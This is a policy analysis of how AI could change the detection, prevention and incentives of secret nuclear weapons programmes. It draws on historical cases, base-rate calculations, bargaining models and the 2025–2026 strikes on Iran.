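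It would probably not have answered it. The American case relied heavily on photographs taken inside and around the building during construction, which officials showed in a video described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* (2008). Syria said the building was a military site, and outsiders would have had much more trouble disproving that without pictures of the interior. They also had little time. The cable says the reactor could have started at any time from early August 2007, and Israel bombed it on 6 September.

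AI would have had less room to speed up discovery of the two Iranian sites. The opposition group announced Natanz roughly a year and a half after construction began, although Iran later told the IAEA that its centrifuge work went back to 1985. Discovering the work before construction began would have required detecting the research and purchasing of the previous sixteen years. Western agencies had followed Fordow for several years before the American, British and French leaders announced it, and no centrifuges were running there at the time of the announcement.

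Yongbyon is the strongest evidence that satellite images can fail to reveal a secret enrichment plant. It was already the most closely watched nuclear site in North Korea, but its enrichment plant became public only when the government showed it to American scientists. Images of a building's roof reveal little about the machines inside. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) estimates that the plant could have produced about 540 kg of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 2020. The discovery came too late to affect North Korea's first bomb, since the country had already tested a weapon in 2006.

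So AI might have brought discovery forward by years in Iraq and Syria, by less at Natanz, and hardly at all at Fordow and Yongbyon. Five sites are too few to give a reliable rate.

### Searching satellite images

The most informative published test of AI for this kind of search was a search for missile sites. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network on fewer than 100 examples and ran it over about 89,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The network narrowed the search to about 2,100 candidate locations, which four people with no experience of image analysis then reviewed in an average of 42 minutes. This was about 80 times faster than a conventional search and about as accurate, scoring roughly 90 per cent on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

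Missile sites of that type have a recognisable layout. Reactors also tend to have telltale features, so a similar system could plausibly help find one under construction. A centrifuge plant gives the network much less to learn from, and there are only a few dozen real examples in the world. The network might learn what the known plants look like and miss one in a different kind of building.

Thermal satellite images are also of limited use, because a modern centrifuge plant gives off too little heat to stand out among factories. Satellites can measure the heat from gaseous diffusion plants, which use an older enrichment technology that needs far more power, although wind distorts the reading. Allison and Herzog report early promise in systems that combine thermal images with AI, but they give no error rates. They add that fully automatic detection remains difficult, partly because states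 deliberately conceal their activities. The IAEA workshop of January 2025 recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, because a model that does well on ordinary images may not do as well on images of nuclear sites.

The most useful change may be more frequent checks of satellite images. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, but no agency has enough analysts to examine all the images. AI can check thousands of places for new roads, power lines or excavation and flag the unusual ones for an analyst. That would help most during construction, when a plant is easiest to see and other governments still have years to respond.

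### Trade records and published work

A programme that buys abroad leaves invoices and records of shipments and payments. Allison and Herzog write that national intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in such data. No agency publishes its hit rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the software adds to tips from suppliers and informants.

The best-known success in this area relied on spies. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, after their intelligence services had penetrated the Khan network. The cargo might not have stood out in trade data alone, because customs records put sensitive machine parts in the same broad categories as ordinary ones. AI can compare an order's buyer, route, price and stated use, and flag a small food company that has ordered a vacuum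 pump it has no obvious need for. But it would also flag many innocent companies with odd orders.

A state that makes its own parts, as many did for simple centrifuges, leaves fewer trade records. Kemp calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult". Trade analysis therefore works better against the states that need the most outside help, such as Libya, than against capable industrial states.

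Published work can reveal a secret programme even in a capable state. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that the subject had become secret. A language model could follow thousands of researchers in many languages and flag when a whole group stops publishing, changes employer or takes up a new subject. Most such changes would have ordinary explanations, such as retirement or a lost grant, so they would give an analyst a reason to look further but would not show that a plant existed.

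### Putting the sources together

AI could probably help most by combining sources that are individually weak. A new building, an unusual order for electrical equipment and a physicist who has moved to a nearby town might all pass unnoticed in separate files. According to the National Academies, American analysts discovered the Soviet programme in the 1940s in much this way, from many unrelated sources ranging from secret intelligence to open literature.

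Allison and Herzog describe how the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests applies machine learning to data from seismic, sound and radiation sensors to tell earthquakes from explosions. It can train and check its models on a huge number of earthquakes and on many past explosions. Developers of a model that searches for secret enrichment plants have no comparable record, so they can't measure its hit rate nearly as well.

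They can measure its false-alarm rate much better, because there are many ordinary buildings to test it on. This helps because false alarms are the main obstacle to searching a whole country.

### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose a country has 50,000 buildings large enough to hold a centrifuge plant, and one of them does. A model examines satellite images of them all. It has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the building with the plant and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each of the other buildings.

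On average the model flags 0.9 real plants and 500 ordinary buildings, so a flagged building has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being the plant (0.9 ÷ 500.9). Someone told only that the model was "99 per cent accurate" would greatly overestimate that chance.

A second source, such as purchasing records, might flag the real plant half the time and an ordinary building 1 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent of the first model's, the buildings flagged by both will include, on average, 0.45 real plants and 5 ordinary buildings. The chance that a building flagged by both is real rises to about 8 per cent (0.45 ÷ 5.45).

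| Evidence required | Chance of flagging the plant | False alarms | Chance that a flagged building is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 90% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Images and purchasing records | 45% | 5 | 8% |
| Both, plus a third source as good as the second | 22.5% | 0.05 | 82% |

Every extra source that must agree also makes the system more likely to miss the plant. With three sources, an alarm is probably correct, but the system misses the plant more than three times out of four. An analyst would do better to rank buildings by all the evidence than to require every source to raise an alarm. Open Nuclear Network points out that the balance between missed cases and false alarms is partly political, and that nobody has decided who should set it for an international inspectorate.

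The 8 per cent figure also depends heavily on the two models making independent errors. If both tend to flag buildings with large electrical installations, they will often make the same mistake. If the second model flagged 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 50 false alarms would remain, and the chance that a building flagged by both is a secret plant would fall below 1 per cent.

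After the 2015 nuclear agreement, the IAEA made at least 60 visits over about three years to places in Iran outside the declared nuclear programme, according to MIT News. At that pace, inspectors would need 25 years to check 500 buildings, but only about three months to check five or six. A second independent source can therefore make the list short enough to check, as long as inspectors can get in.

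A tip from an informant helps even more. If it narrows the search to 50 buildings, the same satellite model produces about half a false alarm on average, and a flagged building has a 65 per cent chance of being the plant (0.9 ÷ 1.39). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had similar help finding Kangson, a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang. They located it in commercial satellite images in 2018, after another group had published an approximate name for it.

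In the 1990s, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. If a detection system raised hundreds of such suspicions, other governments would soon become unwilling to follow them up.

### Forged evidence and the detectors' reply

A state with a secret plant could also use AI to make false images, documents and business records more easily than before. It could run commercial detection models on its own territory to learn how visible the plant is. The IAEA workshop warned that generative AI allows disinformation on an unprecedented scale, in text, images, audio and video.

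In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. Its staff had exposed them quickly because they contained crude errors, such as the wrong officials' names. A forger with a good language model would be less likely to make such mistakes. The Niger forgeries accused a state of something it had not done, but a flood of similar accusations could also help a state hide a real plant. If false material doubled the satellite model's false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 innocent buildings.

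Authenticated sensors, such as cameras or radiation detectors, can attach a cryptographic signature to their data, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it on the way. The signature does not prove that the sensor was pointing at the right place or that the scene was genuine, so inspectors still have to control the device. Independent sources provide another check, on documents as well as satellite images. To pass as real, a false invoice has to agree with the records of the bank, the shipper and the supposed seller.

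The state also can't fully test how visible its programme is. It can buy the commercial images and run the public models, but it has no access to another government's classified satellites or intercepted messages. The National Academies point out that a government can also never be certain whether someone inside has betrayed a secret programme. This uncertainty may deter some attempts even when the chance of discovery is modest.

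Human informants are the hardest source for AI to forge, because an agency can meet them, question them and ask for samples. According to the same National Academies report, human intelligence is the surest way to find hidden stocks of weapons or material, and should be even more valuable for finding secret production, which involves many more people. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people, with no more than 300 at any one time.

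Suppose 300 people know about a plant, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within five years is 78 per cent (1 − 0.999^1,500). If AI let the state run the programme with 150 people, the chance would fall to 53 per cent. The individual leak rate is invented, but the concern is real, because AI that helps a programme with engineering reduces the number of people who could expose it, even if nobody uses AI for deception.

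Once outsiders suspect a specific building, physical evidence can settle most disputes. The National Academies judge it highly likely that samples taken inside a suspect plant would reveal significant enrichment or reprocessing. Inspectors can test one building far more reliably than they can search a country, so AI is most useful for shortening the list of buildings to test.

### How far AI could move d

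Nobody has measured the chance of finding a secret plant in time. Allison and Herzog base their model on a detection probability of about 90 per cent, which they take from the IAEA's target for significant diversions of nuclear material. That target covers material the agency already monitors, so 90 per cent is probably too high for a secret centrifuge plant. Allison and Herzog also assume that the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent, however well a state hides.

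A 60 per cent chance of discovery over a ten-year programme is a reasonable starting value, given the good record with known programmes and the difficulty of finding small enrichment plants. This is equivalent to a discovery rate of about 0.092 a year (1 − e^(−0.092 × 10) ≈ 0.60). It counts any discovery before the first weapon as timely, which is slightly generous.

AI changes both the discovery rate and the length of the programme. In the central estimate above, AI shortens a ten-year programme to 7.75 years. The central assumption for discovery is that AI raises the rate by 40 per cent, after allowing for forged evidence and smaller staffs. The 40 per cent is a judgement, but the history of known sites supports some gain, since earlier discovery looks plausible in two or three of the five cases.

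| | Ten-year programme | 7.75-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate without AI | 60% | 51% |
| Discovery rate 1.4 times as high | 72% | 63% |

d rises by 12 points if only the detectors have AI, falls by 9 if only the programme has it, and rises by about 3 if both do. The detectors need to raise the discovery rate by 29 per cent (10 ÷ 7.75) to make up for the shorter programme, whatever the starting value of d.

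An estimator who has already raised the chance of success because AI speeds up programmes should use the 12-point gain, since using the 3-point figure would count the effect of the shorter programme twice.

In a pessimistic case, AI raises the discovery rate by only 10 per cent and cuts the programme to six years, so d falls to 45 per cent. In an optimistic case, the discovery rate doubles and the programme still takes 9.5 years, so d rises to 82 per cent. AI's effect on d could therefore range from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 22.

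Even with equally good AI, states hiding plants and agencies looking for them may not use it equally well. Allison and Herzog expect the agencies to fall behind because public bodies adopt new tools slowly and may leave promising algorithms unused for years. That seems right for the IAEA, but less so for the large intelligence services, which have found most secret plants and have more money, data and computing power than any likely new nuclear state.

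If both sides had equal AI, the detectors would probably gain against a state that chose plutonium. A reactor is large and takes years to build, and image models can learn to recognise its features. If AI doubled the discovery rate for reactors, d would rise from 60 to 76 per cent even with the shorter programme. A small centrifuge plant that a capable state built with its own parts would give AI less evidence to analyse. If AI raised the discovery rate for such a plant by 20 per cent, d would be 57 per cent, slightly lower than without AI. A state that could choose either route would therefore have more reason to choose enrichment.

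## Estimating how often a detected programme is stopped

Finding a weapons programme lowers the number of nuclear-armed states only if someone then stops it, or if fear of discovery keeps a government from starting one. This section estimates s_d, the chance that an attempt detected in time still produces a weapon. The record is discouraging, because several states got the bomb years after other governments had learned of their work or strongly suspected it.

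### Seven programmes that others knew about

| State | What others knew | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | The United States identified the Dimona reactor in 1960 | Limited inspections, then acceptance | First weapon in 1967 |
| India | Canada and the United States knew it could separate plutonium from the mid-1960s | Warnings | Test in 1974 |
| Pakistan | The United States knew of its enrichment work by 1979 | Sanctions, soon waived | First weapon about 1987 |
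| North Korea | Inspectors found false plutonium accounts in 1992 | A freeze in 1994, later sanctions | Test in 2006 |
| South Korea | The United States knew of its plans by about 1975 | Threats to the alliance and to nuclear trade | Dropped its reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | The United States had evidence in the 1970s and an informant in the 1980s | American demands | Closed its key reactor in 1988 |
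| Libya | Western intelligence had penetrated its supplier by 2003 | Sanctions, talks and a seized cargo | Gave up in 2003 |

American scientists visited Dimona about once a year in the 1960s, but Israel kept them away from its underground reprocessing plant. By 1969 Israel had the bomb, and President Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing Israel over its programme.

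India made its plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada's prime minister warned India in 1971 not to use the plutonium in an explosive, but India held that an explosion could be peaceful. The serious response came only after India's test, when, as Bunk recounts, the main exporters agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only under safeguards and the United States renewed its guarantees to allies. These steps may have restrained other states, but they came too late to stop India.

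Pakistan is the clearest example that evidence of a weapons programme is not enough to stop it. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment work. Eight months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. It waived the sanctions and in 1981 offered a $3.2 billion aid package. From 1985 American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

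In North Korea's case, outsiders did act, and they delayed the programme. President Clinton considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) finds that sanctions on North Korea had limited success when combined with incentives.

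South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, and the United States used that dependence to restrain their nuclear programmes. It persuaded France to cancel its planned sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea, and it made Taiwan dismantle its own reprocessing work in the 1970s. Taiwan later resumed research in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States, and the US government forced the institute to shut its large research reactor.

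Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted other governments to lift sanctions they had imposed mainly over terrorism, and his officials approached British intelligence in March 2003. The seizure of the centrifuge cargo that October showed them how much the West knew. Some writers credit the invasion of Iraq for Gaddafi's decision to give up the programme, and others credit the years of sanctions and earlier talks. Either way, the programme was failing, so he had little to lose by ending it. Libya never had nuclear weapons, although Martin, Tirone and Doyle write in a Bloomberg article of March 2026 that Gaddafi gave up "his own nuclear weapons".

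### Protectors and sanctions

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "sheltered pursuit" for cases where a state gets the bomb while a great power shields it from punishment, usually because that power cares more about something else it wants from the state. The United States sheltered Israel and Pakistan. China has limited the pressure on North Korea because it fears the regime's collapse more than its weapons.

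Four more programmes that foreign governments knew about give a rough test of this idea. South Africa built its bombs after Soviet and American satellites found its test site in 1977. An Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. Argentina and Brazil ended their secret work around 1990, mostly for domestic reasons.

| Position of the discovered state | Cases | Got the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| A great power sheltered it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
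| It depended on the United States, which pressed it to stop | South Korea, Taiwan | 0 of 2 |
| Neither | India, South Africa, Libya, Syria, Argentina, Brazil | 2 of 6 |

This striking pattern partly reflects hindsight. Scholars know that Pakistan had shelter because they know its programme succeeded. Someone making this estimate in 1979, just after American sanctions took effect, would probably have put Pakistan in the bottom row.

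Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that counting only the programmes sanctions halted understates their effect. Since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred governments from starting programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. Leaders whose countries depend on the United States don't start programmes because they expect to lose a lot from sanctions. The governments that do start them are isolated ones, which sanctions hurt least, so imposed sanctions rarely succeed.

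Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a set of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The theory fits the fall in new programmes after the 1970s, but membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew in those years and the Cold War ended soon afterwards, so it is uncertain how much of the fall sanctions explain.

If Miller is right, much of the value of better detection comes from reducing A, the number of attempts, because a government can expect sanctions only if it expects to be discovered. This deterrent effect would be weaker on an ally that no longer trusted American protection.

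### Attacks on nuclear plants

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps explained on Good Authority that in 2007 they began listing every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. They studied sixteen attacks that took place between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed programmes only modestly, and the wartime attacks were even less effective because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were.

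Strikes delayed a programme when the attacker acted well before a bomb was near, which is also when a strike is hardest to justify under international law. If AI detected programmes earlier, governments would have more time to bomb a plant, but they would have to do so while the evidence of a weapon was still weak.

Whether a state attacks another's nuclear programme depends heavily on the relationship between them. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that states were much more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the programme of a country they had recently fought. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

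Both sides cite Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme before anyone could see whether the stronger motive or the slower route mattered more.

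Syria is better evidence than Iraq that bombing can stop a programme. Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But it had relied on North Korean help that it could not easily get again, and a civil war began four years later. Iraq, by contrast, had trained scientists and oil money. A strike is more likely to end a programme that a state cannot rebuild by itself, and AI that replaced some foreign experts would make rebuilding easier.

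### How intelligence affects deals and wars

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that might build a bomb and a rival that watches it. In this model, better intelligence does not always reduce proliferation. An early version of the model appears in Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012).

In each period, the rival either attacks or proposes how to divide whatever the two states dispute. If they stay at peace, the first state decides in secret whether to work on a bomb. The work has two stages, each of which takes a random amount of time. The rival sometimes learns whether the state is working on a bomb and which stage it has reached. Because a bomb would win the state better terms in every later period, it always works on one unless an agreement gives it a reason not to.

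The result depends first on what the rival would do if it found a programme in the second stage. If war would be worse for the rival than losing bargaining power, it never attacks. The state then has nothing to fear, so no deal is possible, and the state eventually gets the bomb even if the rival has perfect intelligence.

A rival that would attack a second-stage programme waits until it sees proof that the programme has reached that stage, or until it has gone so long without news that it considers this likely. Suppose the state has a 30 per cent chance a year of finishing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of finishing the second. Without news, the rival would put the chance of a second-stage programme at 28 per cent after one year, 60 per cent after three years and 77 per cent after five. So a rival can go to war on suspicion alone, and the war may prove unnecessary.

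A deal can prevent both the war and the bomb, but only if cheating is risky enough. For a programme known to be in the second stage, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × C ≥ λ × S

Here λ is the yearly chance that a cheater finishes the bomb, τ is the chance that the rival catches it cheating, C is the combined yearly cost of war to both sides, and S is how much the bomb would shift the division in the cheater's favour. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

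With λ = 0.3, S = 0.2 and C = 0.08 (as shares of the disputed stakes), the deal holds only if τ is at least 64 per cent. If AI raised τ from 60 to 70 per cent, the deal would become enforceable, but a rise from 40 to 50 per cent would not be enough.

In Coe's simulations, better intelligence about how far a programme has progressed sharply reduces mistaken wars. But when intelligence is poor, a small improvement can increase proliferation, because the rival waits longer for clear evidence and the programme sometimes produces a bomb before that evidence arrives. Once intelligence is fairly good, further improvement generally lowers the chance of a bomb but raises the chance of war, because the rival detects and attacks more programmes.

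In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that governments are most likely to reach deals when a programme is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one has a reason to refuse an early deal and keep working. If AI made late detection more reliable but left early detection weak, it could encourage some governments to hold out for the better offer.

The model leaves out limited strikes and sanctions, and it assumes that both sides see the same evidence and that the state wants a bomb. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) in effect relax the last assumption by letting a state refuse inspectors even if it chooses not to build. In their model, the rival sometimes attacks such a state even when the rival's own intelligence has correctly reported that there is no bomb. Iraq had no active programme when it was invaded in 2003, but it had spent years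 obstructing inspectors.

### Iran as the current test

The attacks on Iran are the largest attempt yet to stop a nuclear programme by force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 they began a wider war, and Vice-President J. D. Vance said its goal was to prevent Iran from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon.

The June 2025 attacks did far more damage to Iran's nuclear programme than those of the 2026 war. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Before the 2025 attacks, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards the estimate was nine months to a year, and it had not changed after two months of the 2026 war. American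 forces mostly bombed conventional military targets in that war, although Israel also hit some nuclear ones.

The White House said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*. That claim can be roughly right about the plants without contradicting the intelligence estimate, which also depends on material Iran had already enriched. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said Iran probably still had all of that material in tunnels too deep for American bombs, according to Adevărul's *Iranul ar avea nevoie de un an pentru a construi o armă*. Inspectors have been unable to check whether the material is still there.

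At the midpoints of the two estimates, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a first bomb. If a programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending in any given year, as assumed earlier, six more months reduce its chance of success by only about a twentieth (1 − 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.05). A strike would cancel this gain if it made the government 6 per cent more likely to attempt a bomb, for example by raising the chance from 50 to 53 per cent. This calculation undervalues the attacks because the estimates cover only a first bomb. Without its enrichment plants, Iran would find it much harder to build an arsenal, and Israel and the United States could strike again.

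People who favour the delay reading also point to the loss of expertise. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that bombing cannot destroy science but can certainly destroy know-how. Killing specialists could make it harder for Iran to build a working device, and outside estimates of the delay in months probably wouldn't reflect that.

The opposing view is that the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to build a bomb. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (Chellaney, 2025) suggested within days of the first strikes that they might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) had already cited the strike on Osirak as a warning. "Inevitable" is too strong, because Iran has had the motive and skill for decades without finishing a weapon. But Iraq's response to the Osirak strike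 makes it plausible that the attacks strengthened Iran's motive.

Iran's intentions are the largest unknown. American intelligence and the IAEA had judged that Iran halted its organised weapons work in 2003. If so, the strikes hit a threshold state whose government had not decided to build a bomb, and there was no attempt under way for them to stop. It then matters most whether the attacks make a decision to build one more likely, which would raise A. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a secret decision made since the attacks from continued hesitation.

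Diplomacy has not resolved the uncertainty. An interim American-Iranian memorandum provided for inspectors to return, and Grossi said in June 2026 that they would (Pandey 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). In November, however, Iran's deputy foreign minister said they would get no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. It said nobody could demand inspections while it faced "killings, sabotage and aggression", as quoted in News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*.

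If force works only through repeated strikes, s_d also depends on how long the attackers are willing to continue them. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that by late August the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support while the nuclear programme remained unresolved.

### A number for s_d

Five of the eleven discovered programmes in the table of protectors (45 per cent) produced a weapon. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 77 per cent. The eleven do not include Iran because its case is still open.

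Using 45 per cent directly would clash with the earlier estimates. The central baseline has an average success rate of 36 per cent, and the starting value for d is 60 per cent. With an s_d of 0.45, undetected attempts would succeed only 22 per cent of the time, so discovery would double a programme's chances, which is hard to believe. A more plausible explanation is that large, competent programmes are both easier to notice and more likely to succeed, while small or failing ones escape attention.

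To estimate the effect of AI, we need to isolate how discovery changes the outcome of an otherwise identical programme. Reasonable central values are 0.30 for s_d and 0.45 for s_u, which give the 36 per cent average (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.45).

| View of the response | s_d | s_u | New nuclear-armed states prevented in a decade if d rises by 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery makes no difference | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
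| Central | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Discovery is usually decisive | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The last column uses the central baseline of 1.1 attempts a decade. Even in the bottom row, the improvement in detection from AI prevents only one new nuclear-armed state in about two hundred years. If governments could cut s_d from 0.30 to 0.20 by responding better, with no change in detection, they would prevent about 0.07 new nuclear-armed states a decade, more than three times the central gain from detection.

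Deterrence would add to the benefit. If a higher risk of discovery persuaded one government in twenty not to start a programme, it would prevent another 0.02 nuclear-armed states a decade. Miller's findings make an effect of that size plausible, but nobody has measured how governments' decisions respond to better surveillance.

### Sabotage, targeting, proof and sanctions enforcement

Stuxnet is the precedent for sabotage by computer. Security researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected the controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz and changed the machines' speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around that time.

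Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme but did not stop it. Losing a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz for a full year would have cut output by about six weeks' worth, but Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium there in 2010 than in 2009. Stuxnet may have done further damage by making engineers distrust their equipment and look for faults in the wrong places.

AI could help attackers find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Stuxnet's makers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the software into a network with no internet connection, probably through a person. AI would help less with those two things. Plant operators could also use AI to check their systems and notice readings that look too regular. A reasonable guess is that sabotage would become more frequent and each operation would still delay a programme by months.

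AI should improve targeting most where attackers have lacked information, as in Iraq in 1991, when they knew of only a small fraction of the nuclear sites. It would help little against the uranium in Iran's deep tunnels, which is protected by rock. It could also make individual scientists easier to track. According to researchers at Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. The researchers warn that such attacks may provoke a backlash because of doubts about their legality and morality.

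Cheaper and more precise attacks would not necessarily make a negotiated end to a programme more likely. In Bas and Coe's model, cheaper war helps a deal if it makes an empty threat credible. If the threat was already credible, the two sides save less by agreeing, so the deal becomes harder to enforce. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a measure discouraging one potential proliferator may encourage another.

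AI could also help an accuser persuade other governments. An intelligence service often cannot publish its best evidence without exposing a source. Analysts could use AI to look for the same activity in commercial images and trade records, which other governments can check for themselves. The false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 made such independent checks more valuable. But better forgeries would let an accused government more plausibly dismiss genuine pictures as fakes.

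AI's most promising use here may be in enforcing sanctions. Companies that evade sanctions change their names, hide who owns their ships and switch off tracking signals. AI can link those changes across millions of records and give customs officers and banks a list to check while a cargo is still at sea. But a government that wanted the trade to continue could ignore the list.

### What AI does not supply

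Governments often know enough to act but decide that something else matters more. For years a UN panel of experts documented how North Korea evaded sanctions. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The veto ended the panel, and better data analysis would not have prevented this.

Kaplow (2015) argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator also look at its wider record of joining arms control treaties to judge whether punishment would work and how much damage the violation will do. A country with a good record may therefore get the benefit of the doubt for longer. AI might make the facts of a violation clearer, but governments would still have to judge what the violator wants.

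Friendship between governments also affects how they respond to a detected programme. In February 2026, as the United States prepared to attack Iran, the White House sent Congress a report that favoured possible cooperation with Saudi Arabia on enrichment and reprocessing, according to Martin and colleagues. American officials said such a deal would give them a clearer view of the Saudi programme. They may be right, but a government that wants to protect a close partnership also has more reason to overlook what it sees.

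Promises are as hard to keep as threats. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president. A reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's work took this as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a government agrees to a deal, but a government that expects the next president to restore the sanctions has little reason to give up a programme that took decades to build.

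Given these limits, a reasonable central estimate is that AI lowers s_d from 0.30 to 0.27, mostly through better sanctions enforcement and evidence that other governments can check. It could fall to 0.20 if AI helped unite the major powers behind early pressure. It could rise to 0.33 if forged evidence divided them or if easier attacks led more governments under suspicion to conclude that only a finished bomb would protect them. These figures exclude the effect of faster programmes, which the estimate of time saved already includes.

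## Whether AI-empowered rivals make more states want the bomb

Stopping weapons programmes matters only if governments start them. Advanced AI could raise A, the number of attempts in a decade, by giving a few states so much power that others want nuclear weapons for protection. This equaliser argument has five premises:

1. AI gives a few states large military, cyber or economic advantages.
2. States that fear them see nuclear weapons as an equaliser.
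3. A small arsenal would deter even a rival with much better AI.
4. The state can build the arsenal before anyone stops it.
5. No cheaper protection would do.

The argument's five premises affect one another. A rival strong enough to frighten a state, for example, is also better able to stop its programme. Multiplying the premises' probabilities would therefore be misleading. At 70 per cent each, it would give the argument only a 17 per cent chance of being right (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

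Governments also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Karl Mueller of the RAND research organisation argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the technology's actual pace. So a state could arm itself against an AI advantage that its rival never gains.

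### Who makes the argument about AI

Most writers on AI and international security make parts of this argument but don't draw its conclusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about five problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people: sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and greater instability. Wonder weapons or a shift in power could frighten a government into wanting the bomb, but Mitre does not list that reaction.

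Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the boldest claims about AI's military value in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state dominate the rest, whether or not it neutralised their nuclear weapons. If they are right, a small new arsenal would protect a state poorly. They expect threatened states to sabotage the rival's AI instead. In a Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they suggest that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to pull ahead.

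Writers on middle powers, the countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI, come closest to recommending nuclear weapons. The research group Forethought advises these countries to "maintain" a nuclear second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but only states that already have nuclear weapons can follow that advice.

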